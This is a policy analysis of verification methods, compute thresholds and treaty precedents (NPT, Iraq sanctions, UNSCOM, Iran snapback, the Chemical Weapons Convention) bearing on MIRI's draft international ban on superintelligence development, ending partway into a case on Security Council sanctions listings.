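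Military force is the most frightening power in the draft, but strong states already have it. The United States could bomb a data centre without Article XII. Under the article, it would at least have to publish a list of targets and a promise to stop, and other governments could hold it to both. However, Article XII also calls on those governments not to retaliate, so an attack may have fewer consequences for the attacker than it would without any agreement.

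Rivalry between the two governments protects each of them, but it protects a third country only when one of them takes its side. It would not protect a Brazilian laboratory whose files interested both inspectors. Scher and colleagues kept the council small partly so that it could change the rules quickly. Speed is a good reason to let two governments decide on an inspection or an emergency threshold, but a weaker reason to let them decide on amendments. The draft could require a majority of all parties to approve an amendment that widens the mandate before it takes effect, and leave amendments that narrow the mandate to the council.

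## What technical studies show about monitoring only computing power

Advocates of compute-only verification want inspectors to be able to check a laboratory's compliance without opening its files. A Brazilian laboratory, for example, would then have less to fear from two foreign inspectors. Studies so far suggest that compute-only verification could work for very large data centres after some years of engineering, but MIRI's draft covers much smaller ones.

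*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. An inspector has to establish that the owner of a data centre did the computing it declared, that this computing obeyed the rules, that the same chips did nothing else, and that the owner has no hidden chips. The system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator only has to get past one.

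Inspectors can look for hidden chips without learning what anyone does with the declared ones. But a person or a program has to examine the model, the code and the data to confirm that a training run obeyed the rules. Users' privacy depends largely on who does this and how much of the information is shared outside the facility.

### What each method reveals

The table draws on Baker and colleagues and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey by two MIRI researchers. Both assume that a government is trying to deceive the inspectors, which is a much harder case than deception by a company.

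| Method | What the checker learns | What stays hidden | Readiness in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they are | What the chips do | Usable at once, if owners report honestly |
| On-site inspectors and cameras | How many chips there are, the layout of the site, who enters | What the chips calculate | Usable at once |
| Location signals from chips | The rough position of each chip | Everything else | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
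| Power and heat sensors | Roughly how much computing takes place | Which model and whose data | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Work inside a single chip | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Logs kept by the chips | Code, model and data | Very little, unless the logs stay encrypted | Too insecure to rely on against a state |
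| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared code and data produce the declared result | Undeclared work | Needs computers that both sides trust |

A register of chips reveals the least about users. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which chips much less sensitive than a record of what the chips compute. Attackers could still use the list to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues play down this risk because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but a small state in the CTB's register might not be able to deter an attack as those two countries could.

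Owners can also leave chips off a register, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting generally does not replace outside checks. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, the chips themselves might report where they are. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and time its reply to work out the farthest away it could be. This would reveal only a general location and require no visit, but it would fail if someone extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

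Inspectors who measure only electricity use cannot learn whose medical records a model was trained on, but they also learn little about compliance. High-level readings such as power use may show whether chips are training a model or running one, but Baker and colleagues find them too coarse to complete any of the four checks. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult against a state that is trying to defeat it. It becomes more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code, since they can then learn what each type of work looks like on their instruments. High-level monitoring may therefore work well only after a more intrusive inspection.

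Limiting the connections between chips may be better than reading what passes through them. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can easily carry text, so people can use a finished model, but it is too slow for the group to usefully join a large training run spread across many sites. Inspectors need to see the equipment but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough.

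That design suits a higher limit than MIRI's, though. MIRI's draft bans training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 128 H100s working alone at half their top speed would reach in about three months. To enforce that limit, inspectors would still have to find out what each group of chips was doing.

### Checking work without seeing it

To have its work re-run, an owner must supply the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different points in training. The checker picks some stretches of the training at random, repeats the calculations, and sees whether the results roughly match. Re-running the work exposes nearly everything a laboratory would like to keep secret, so the two sides have to agree on a safe place to do it.

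Baker and colleagues propose a computer room that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, which protects the test from tampering. The owner controls the outer room, supervises the operators and limits how much information leaves. If the only output is a pass or a fail, the inspectors learn very little else. Baker and colleagues list building such rooms among the problems that engineers still have to solve.

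Confidential Computing, a security feature in some recent AI chips, could do something similar without a guarded room. The laboratory encrypts its model, the inspectors encrypt their test, and both allow only one agreed program, on particular hardware, to read them. The chip runs the program and signs the result, so the inspectors can tell that the program produced it.

Two early versions of such tools exist. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, that used these features for confidential safety tests. Developers have also released a limited open-source tool that produces a signed certificate of which code and data went into a model. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But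 Baker and colleagues find that most of the schemes they examine also depend on secure hardware, and they expect hackers to be able to break current versions of it.

Techniques like these protect secrets but don't limit which rules can be checked. As Baker and colleagues point out, the same testing equipment could be used whatever the rules are. Their examples include limits on military models and a requirement that widely used models promote norms such as truthfulness. A government could also use the equipment to find out reliably whether a model had been trained on a banned newspaper, without seeing any other file.

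An owner could guard against this by reading each test before agreeing to it. But an owner who knows the test can also prepare for it, so Baker and colleagues suggest that keeping some details confidential may be best. If a test is secret, nobody outside the enforcing body can see whether it goes beyond the mandate. The treaty could reduce this risk by having another member state read every secret test.

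AI auditors might also help. MIRI suggests that AI could classify work or evaluate models without leaking sensitive data, and the parties could wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards, unlike a human inspector's. They would still have to trust the auditor, and somebody would have to choose its instructions.

### How soon it could work

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. This implies that a ban introduced soon would be most intrusive in its first years. MIRI's draft would likewise give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant devices that would need fewer visits. The draft does not require inspectors to leave once the devices work.

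*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is somewhat more optimistic, even though it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Verifying rules on AI development in data centres would take a few years of serious effort, and other agreements would need major investment. The more recent *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. It was written by Chinese and Western researchers working together, which is the kind of cooperation it recommends.

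Chip security is one of the biggest obstacles. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own chip security technology and that of its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Putting a separate secure processor next to each chip would be cheaper. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Funding for this work was tiny compared with the cost of the chips. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024, and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally.

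These judgements apply to large operations. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and say it may be practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is fifteen times the level above which MIRI's proposal would ban training, and 1,500 times the level at which its monitoring would start.

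Baker and colleagues left out smaller operations partly because checking them could mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. Checking them would also take more precise methods, since a small violation is hard to tell from measurement error. They note that leaving these operations out could be an advantage because it limits government overreach, but they aren't sure that an advanced model has to run at large scale to be dangerous. MIRI's draft covers much of what they left out, so it gives up much of this protection against overreach.

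### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that they reach 50 percent of this speed:

- 16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
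- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years

An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them working at full speed in that format would take the same time.

Two years gives an informant or an intelligence agency a fair chance of discovering the project.

The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. At MIRI's threefold yearly rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). The next table shows what happens before then, and its last column gives the largest cluster that would still need at least two years.

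| Years of threefold progress | FLOP needed to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster limit that keeps the two-year margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1 chip |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | Less than one chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | Less than one chip |

After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do as much in two years as 16 can now. MIRI's draft anticipates that the CTB might have to lower the limit to eight chips, but at this rate that would offset less than eight months of progress. The CTB could accept a shorter margin and watch more closely for long training runs, which would mean monitoring many more people, or it could keep lowering the limit until it applied to individual owners.

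### How fast the requirement falls

MIRI took the threefold figure from a study that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several similar estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power required halves about every eight months, and Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. A third estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), is also roughly threefold, but it is based on the price of running models on benchmark tests, so it only weakly supports a figure about training.

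MIRI's own later analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), found much faster progress. It identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least training computation, then fitted a trend line for each level. The median trend was a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Both figures include post-training. For the following year, it forecast an improvement of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

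| Yearly improvement | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 20-fold | 18 months |
| 60-fold | 13 to 14 months |
| 200-fold | 10 months |

"Catch-up" progress is how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing result falls. It is useful for estimating when a small cluster could reproduce today's leading models, but it doesn't measure how quickly anyone could build superintelligence. The trend was also measured over years when large companies were free to improve their methods. A research ban that worked would slow it, so the chip limits could remain unchanged only if the research controls succeeded.

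In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's base models, a measure of how poorly they predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, but since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

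The threefold figure for yearly improvement in algorithms measures how much less computation is needed to reach the same result. METR's chart plots loss against each model's release date, and a company can lower the loss with a better algorithm or by using more chips. The chart therefore doesn't show that the yearly improvement in algorithms has risen from threefold to 21-fold. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips, an analyst would need to know how much computation went into each model.

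The steep decline may also reflect a backlog, in which case it could be temporary. The pseudonymous LessWrong forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating, but acknowledges that the test sample was small and that changes in how models split up text can affect the scores. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching jump. METR researchers suggest this might be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

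The data still count against setting a limit and never revising it. Progress was slow for three years and then fast, so an agency that extrapolated from the average would have been wrong in both periods. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's gains over that time came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. An agency that monitored only pretraining would have missed most of those gains.

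Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the corresponding curve for Anthropic and welcomed shared measures. Kaplan cautioned, however, that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A treaty limit on loss would track ability more closely than a FLOP limit would, but inspectors would have to test the model itself rather than monitor only computing power.

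### From chips to people

Steady progress at the historical rate would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and think trying would be morally undesirable. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start, so counting chips would be no use against it.

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well, and because ideas don't use much electricity, that means monitoring people. The plan is not compute-only.

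Baker and colleagues accept the same premise but think that, because it probably isn't feasible to prevent any fixed level of capability indefinitely, states should use verification to watch the most advanced models and build up defences before the same abilities spread. If states needed more time, they could restrict chip production and perhaps AI experiments that use a lot of computing power. An agency could police those experiments through data centres, without asking what researchers say to each other, but it would miss discoveries that need only a few chips. Scher and colleagues also reply that some AI-enabled attacks may be too difficult to defend against at all.

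Even a regime that doesn't ban research might monitor people, because the methods for doing so are the most ready to use. Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of verification, of which three rely on technology and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Secrets are hard to keep in large teams such as those behind GPT-4, for which OpenAI named 287 contributors, and the Gemini models, for which Google named 1,254. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be able to notice a violation.

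There are ways to make such methods less invasive. Interviewers could keep to a short list of agreed questions, and employees could have regular private meetings with inspectors so that they can report a violation without attracting attention. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more effective, but don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. A laboratory might still prefer sensors on its chips to interviews with its staff. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree in advance on a narrow set of claims to check and keep everything else private, including customer data, an approach that would be just as useful in interviews.

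### Licences that chips must renew

Some verification devices can also enforce the rules. A compliance-locked chip blocks prohibited work, or slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence confirming that its owner is complying. Hidden chips would soon become useless without renewals, so inspectors would have much less searching to do. But as with the chip licences in Aguirre's plan, whoever signs the licences could cut an owner off by not renewing them, and Baker and colleagues warn of "adversarial use".

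The threat could work without anyone carrying it out. For example, a government in a trade dispute might make a concession because its hospitals' licences are about to expire.

Longer licences would give an owner more time to object, but also more time to break the rules. A data centre with 1,000 H100s at half speed reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. To stop a violation on that scale before it is complete, a licence has to expire sooner than that, which leaves less than two weeks to settle any dispute. A cluster of 16 chips would take almost two years to reach the same total, so its licence could last nearly that long. An agency could therefore give small users long licences and reserve short ones for big data centres, where the danger is greater and the owners have better legal representation.

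Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring unanimous consent to shut chips down would protect their owners, but requiring it to renew licences would let any one state cut them off. Suppose five states hold keys and each has an independent 10 percent chance of withholding its signature for a selfish reason. If a renewal needs all five signatures, it fails 41 percent of the time. If any three are enough, it fails less than 1 percent of the time.

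Majority renewal also has a drawback, because a violator with three friendly keyholders could keep its chips running. The others would then have to rely on inspections and sanctions.

One design in Baker and colleagues' work avoids giving the inspecting side a veto. The inspected state would own the few chips that issue licences, and inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. The state could keep its own data centres running, but it could not license a hidden one without the inspectors finding out. The state would keep spare chips in secure places in case an enemy sabotaged the originals.

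The devices also need protection from their makers. Baker and colleagues recommend open designs that every party has examined and, in many cases, no internet connection, so that nobody can easily send a command to thousands of devices at once. An instant remote off switch would need such a connection. States would therefore have to choose between being able to stop a dangerous training run within minutes and being sure that no foreign government could shut down their data centres just as quickly.

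## How similar clauses have worked in existing treaties

Much of the monitoring equipment a ban would need does not exist yet, but most of its legal clauses have appeared in treaties for decades. Nearly every article of MIRI's draft borrows from older treaties. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that states will accept a mechanism, but not that it will achieve its purpose.

To learn how a treaty clause works in practice, one has to look at what happened when somebody used it. A case can show how a clause fails, who noticed, and whether they could do anything about it. A few hand-picked cases can't give a success rate, because scandals are easy to find, while an inspector who does the job properly leaves little for historians to write about.

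### A treaty with a decision date

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. Italy and West Germany, among others, had objected to a permanent treaty because they would be permanently giving up nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty therefore required a conference at the end of the term, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

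This clause is weaker than a sunset clause, because it did not allow the parties to let the treaty end in 1995. A short extension might still have led to the treaty ending some years later, and the states without nuclear weapons could use that possibility to bargain. At a conference in New York in May 1995, the parties agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers accepted more thorough reviews, a set of disarmament principles that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

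States opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature on time, but it has never come into force, and they have not established the Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. In 2013, Egypt's delegates walked out of a preparatory meeting over the lack of progress on the zone, but won no concessions.

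It's hard to know how much the missing deadline is to blame for this, because the nuclear powers might have ignored a temporary treaty too. The permanent treaty has also done much of what its supporters wanted. It has 191 parties, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and Scher and colleagues note that most experts credit it with keeping down the number of nuclear powers.

MIRI's draft has no such decision date, so smaller members would never have the bargaining position that smaller NPT members had in 1995. Adding a 25-year term alone would not give it to them, because a majority of all parties decided in 1995, while under MIRI's rules the United States and China would decide alone. Also, if the NPT had lapsed, most countries would still have needed years to build a bomb, whereas if MIRI's treaty lapsed, a company with a big enough data centre could start a previously banned training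 run the same week.

Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the NPT's compromise, in which the parties must choose between a long and a short extension, and the ban does not lapse if they fail to agree. They would also have to specify which extension applies in a deadlock, which the NPT left unclear.

### Sanctions that one government could keep alive

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, with no end date. After the war, in April 1991, the council said the ban on Iraqi exports would end once it agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. It also promised to review the sanctions every 60 days.

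Ending the measure required a new Security Council decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto. A veto normally stops the council from acting, but here it let a single government keep a measure in force after the others had changed their minds. The international lawyer David Caron called this a "reverse veto" in 1993.

The United States was fairly open about using it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that Washington did not agree with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Later that year, President Clinton suggested that the sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power. France and Russia wanted to ease them. The council held dozens of reviews but did not lift the trade sanctions until May 2003, after the United States and Britain had overthrown the Iraqi government. American investigators concluded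 the following year that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

The UN Security Council's sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date. From 1996, Iraq could sell some oil to buy food and medicine, but the council had to renew this permission about every six months.

Under MIRI's draft, each member of the Executive Council would hold a reverse veto over the whole ban, meaning that it alone could block the ban from being lifted. The review conference every three years would not fix this, just as the 60-day reviews of the sanctions on Iraq did not, because neither could change anything. When Washington changed its demands, Iraq could at least point to a written condition for lifting the sanctions. The articles of MIRI's draft contain no such condition for lifting the ban.

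The comparison is too harsh in one respect. The embargo did the United States little harm, and ordinary Iraqis suffered most from it. A ban on superintelligence would bind companies in every country, including the United States and China, so a government that kept it in force for bad reasons would bear some of the harm itself.

Caron proposed that when the council imposes a measure, the same resolution should set a different voting rule for ending it. Around 2000, the council began using a simpler remedy, time limits (or sunset clauses) on new sanctions. Its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were then at war, ran for 12 months from May 2000. The two countries made peace that December, and in May 2001 the embargo lapsed without a vote to end it, as advocates of sunset clauses intend.

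When a monitoring body's mandate needs regular renewal, a single state with a veto can shut it down. The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024, thirteen of the council's fifteen members voted to renew it. Russia, which the panel had been investigating for buying North Korean arms, vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed a month later.

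Expiry dates on the most intrusive powers, such as interviews with AI researchers, could limit surveillance, but they are risky if renewal needs a violator's vote. Either the United States or China could let the interviews lapse just as the interviewers were close to uncovering a violation. It would be safer to let a majority of all parties decide on renewal, without vetoes.

### The Iran deal's expiry dates

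Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and monitoring in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore those sanctions without Russia or China stopping them, so the deal included a rule known as snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning, because a veto could only block that resolution.

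The deal also had expiry dates. The UN's arms embargo on Iran ended in 2020, and its missile restrictions ended in 2023. The remaining UN framework, including snapback, was to end on 18 October 2025.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Nearly all the other Security Council members replied that a country outside the deal no longer had that right, and they continued the sanctions relief. France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the deal, triggered snapback in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief got only four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September, Mishra (2025) reported for the UN's news service. Russia and China then proposed extending the deal until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). That draft also got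 only four votes, and Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025) reported that the sanctions would return at 8 p.m. in New York the day after the vote.

So the clause worked as its drafters intended, even though two permanent members, China and Russia, opposed its use and did not accept the result. One objection, given by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), was that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which allows 35 days to settle a disagreement before anyone may invoke snapback. Iran Daily's *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231* reported that the three countries wrote to the UN Secretary-General in October, saying that the whole resolution had expired.

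The argument was still going on in June 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that Russia objected even to holding a meeting on the subject and lost the vote 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. UN staff treat the sanctions as in force. The committee that should oversee them can't function normally, and the United States accused Russia and China of blocking the committee's regular report. Liberia proposed that UN officials report to the council in the meantime.

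The Director-General's 30-day emergency orders in MIRI's draft also have a default that takes effect without a vote. Iran's case suggests that the trigger is the weak point of such a mechanism, since opponents who couldn't block the result denied that the Europeans had validly started the process. An emergency order could be challenged in the same way, because MIRI's draft allows one whenever "inaction poses a security risk" but doesn't define how to establish that.

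The expiry date also influenced when the Europeans acted. Snapback required 30 days' notice, so they had to trigger it by about 18 September 2025 or lose it. The deadline forced a decision that governments had put off for years, which could be seen as a success, but it may also have cut short a negotiation that needed a few more months. Any sunset clause on an enforcement power probably creates the same temptation to use the power before it expires.

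MIRI hopes that its procedures for disputes, amendments and withdrawal would give states an alternative to war. The Iran deal offers little support for that hope, because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before anyone triggered snapback, and attacked Iran again in 2026. However, Israel had never joined the deal and the United States had left it. Under MIRI's plan, the strongest military powers would belong to the agreement and have more to lose if it collapsed.

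### Inspectors with two employers

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had few experts of its own and no intelligence service, so governments lent it people, equipment and information. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and a large biological weapons factory.

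In the mid-1990s, the UN Special Commission began intercepting Iraqi radio messages to find out how Iraq hid things so well from its inspectors. Some of the units it listened to also protected Saddam Hussein. In early 1999, *The Boston Globe* and *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the inspections for its own spying. According to the *Post*, the Americans had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system without telling the commission's leaders.

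By then the inspectors had already left, in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years and might have thrown them out regardless. But it had also long accused them of spying, and the accusation now turned out to be at least partly right, which made it much harder to argue for their return. Nobody inspected Iraqi weapons sites for almost four years, apart from limited visits to declared nuclear material.

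The council responded by replacing UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should pass only from governments to the inspectors. Between November 2002 and March 2003, the new commission made more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. This finding was correct, but it didn't prevent the invasion.

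Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM as a precedent for using force. Their note on it mentions Iraq's non-compliance and the bombing but not the spying. Their draft would make the two-way exchange of information official, since intelligence services would help with the inspections and the two powers on the council would see all the results.

Being open about the two powers receiving raw data removes the deception. They would also have inspectors in each other's facilities, a protection Iraq never had. All other countries would be in Iraq's position, with their data centres open to both powers' inspectors and no raw data in return. Blix's rule would be a real safeguard for them. The draft already has a similar rule for challenge inspections, where the team gives the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Drafters could extend that limit to ordinary training runs in third countries,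 if Washington and Beijing would accept the inspectors' conclusions instead of the raw data.

### The inspection nobody asks for

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. A member that suspects another of violating it can demand a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory. MIRI's proposed version of these inspections has different rules about who can stop one.

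| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed to stop it | Three quarters of a 41-member council, within 12 hours | One of the two council members |
| Vote of the accused state | None | Full veto, if it sits on the council |
| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General picks from an approved list, and the accused can't remove anyone after notice of the inspection | The accused and the accuser must both approve the team |
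| Deadline for access to the site | Up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country | 24 hours |

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state very little room to avoid a challenge inspection, but no state is known to have requested one. The United States never did, though it repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's first years. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected violation. If the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and helped its rival, which may demand an inspection in return.

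The threat alone may have kept some states in compliance, or everyone may have stopped taking it seriously. The number of requests is zero, which is consistent with both explanations.

Syria is the most awkward example. The United States, Britain and France bombed three sites there a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited the centre in 2017 and reported no banned activity. An inspection might have shown whether that had changed, but it might also have given Syria, which had lied to inspectors before, days to remove evidence.

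MIRI's draft also makes it possible to take a Protective Action without an inspection first. Inspection isn't among the steps the draft lists to try beforehand, although the list is open-ended. Adding it would take only a few words and, with a 24-hour deadline, delay action by only about a day. But the addition would mean little unless the council lost its power to block inspections by doing nothing. MIRI could fix this by restoring the convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, although that would need a council with more than two members.

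The convention's routine inspections have a much better record. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 between April 1997 and June 2014, in over 80 countries, including visits to more than 2,000 industrial sites. In 2023, the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Routine inspections check what a state has declared and imply no accusation, which is probably a large part of why states tolerate them.

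The inspectors have also stayed within their limits reasonably well, with no scandal on the scale of UNSCOM's. The convention has detailed rules to protect a site's secrets during a challenge inspection, and allows its owners to cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. These protections would not transfer well to AI. A chemical plant's owners can cover its control panels while inspectors take samples to test for banned substances. In a training run, the code and data that inspectors need to check are also the owner's main secrets.

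### Dismissing a Director-General

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. In 2000, member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year before his first term was due to end. In February 2002, the United States told him to resign.

The American government accused Bustani of bad financial management, secrecy and ruining staff morale. Bustani believed the real reasons were his attempts to bring Iraq into the convention and his insistence that American companies accept the same inspections as everyone else's. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) collected the arguments at the time. A State Department official called the explanation about Iraq silly. Trevor Findlay, who ran a London research centre on treaty verification, thought the American campaign was ham-fisted but agreed that the organisation had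 management problems. Douglas Scott, the head of a Canadian disarmament group, replied that about a quarter of the complaints resulted from a shortage of money, for which the United States was largely to blame.

The United States first asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in José Bustani, the organisation's director-general. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, which left it short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States then called a special session of all members, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April 2002, 48 states, a third of the convention's 145 members, voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget and had reportedly threatened to stop paying.

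Five days before the vote, Bustani used the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) to send every member copies of his letters to the US government, so the other governments could see what was happening. They had the votes to prevent it, but most of those that disliked it evidently preferred not to quarrel with Washington.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because the dismissal was political and a Director-General isn't an ordinary member of staff. In July 2003, the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* rejected both arguments and set the dismissal aside. The judges held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, so the states that appoint one can't end the term whenever they like. Those states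 might do so for grave misconduct, but only after the head has had a proper chance to respond before an independent and impartial body. The judges did not decide whether the American complaints were true.

Bustani had not asked for his job back. He received the salary he would have earned until May 2005, plus 50,000 euros in damages and 5,000 in costs. The OPCW, whose independence the judges were defending, had to pay, and its members included states that had voted to keep him. The ruling gave future Directors-General a strong legal argument, but it did not cost the United States much.

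MIRI's draft does not list permitted grounds for recalling the Director-General, require a hearing, or let anyone outside the council review the decision. Under the council's usual consensus rule, though, the United States could not on its own have removed José Bustani, the OPCW's Director-General. China voted to keep him in 2002, and that vote would have blocked his removal.

Money would be the easier way to put pressure on a Director-General. Under MIRI's proposal, the two council members would fund the entire regular budget, so a threat from either to stop paying would be far more serious than the American threat was in 2002. A Director-General who annoyed both governments, for example by defending a third country against them, would have no protection. The treaty could give the Director-General a right to a hearing and accept the jurisdiction of an existing tribunal. UNESCO, the UN's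 cultural agency, decided in 1999 to include tribunal jurisdiction in its Director-General's contract. Spreading the budget over more members would be harder to negotiate but would probably help more.

### Getting off the list

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, lost access to his money in Europe in October 2001, after a Security Council committee put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Nobody gave Kadi the evidence or a hearing. At the time, only a government could ask the committee to remove a name, and any one of its 15 members could block the removal.

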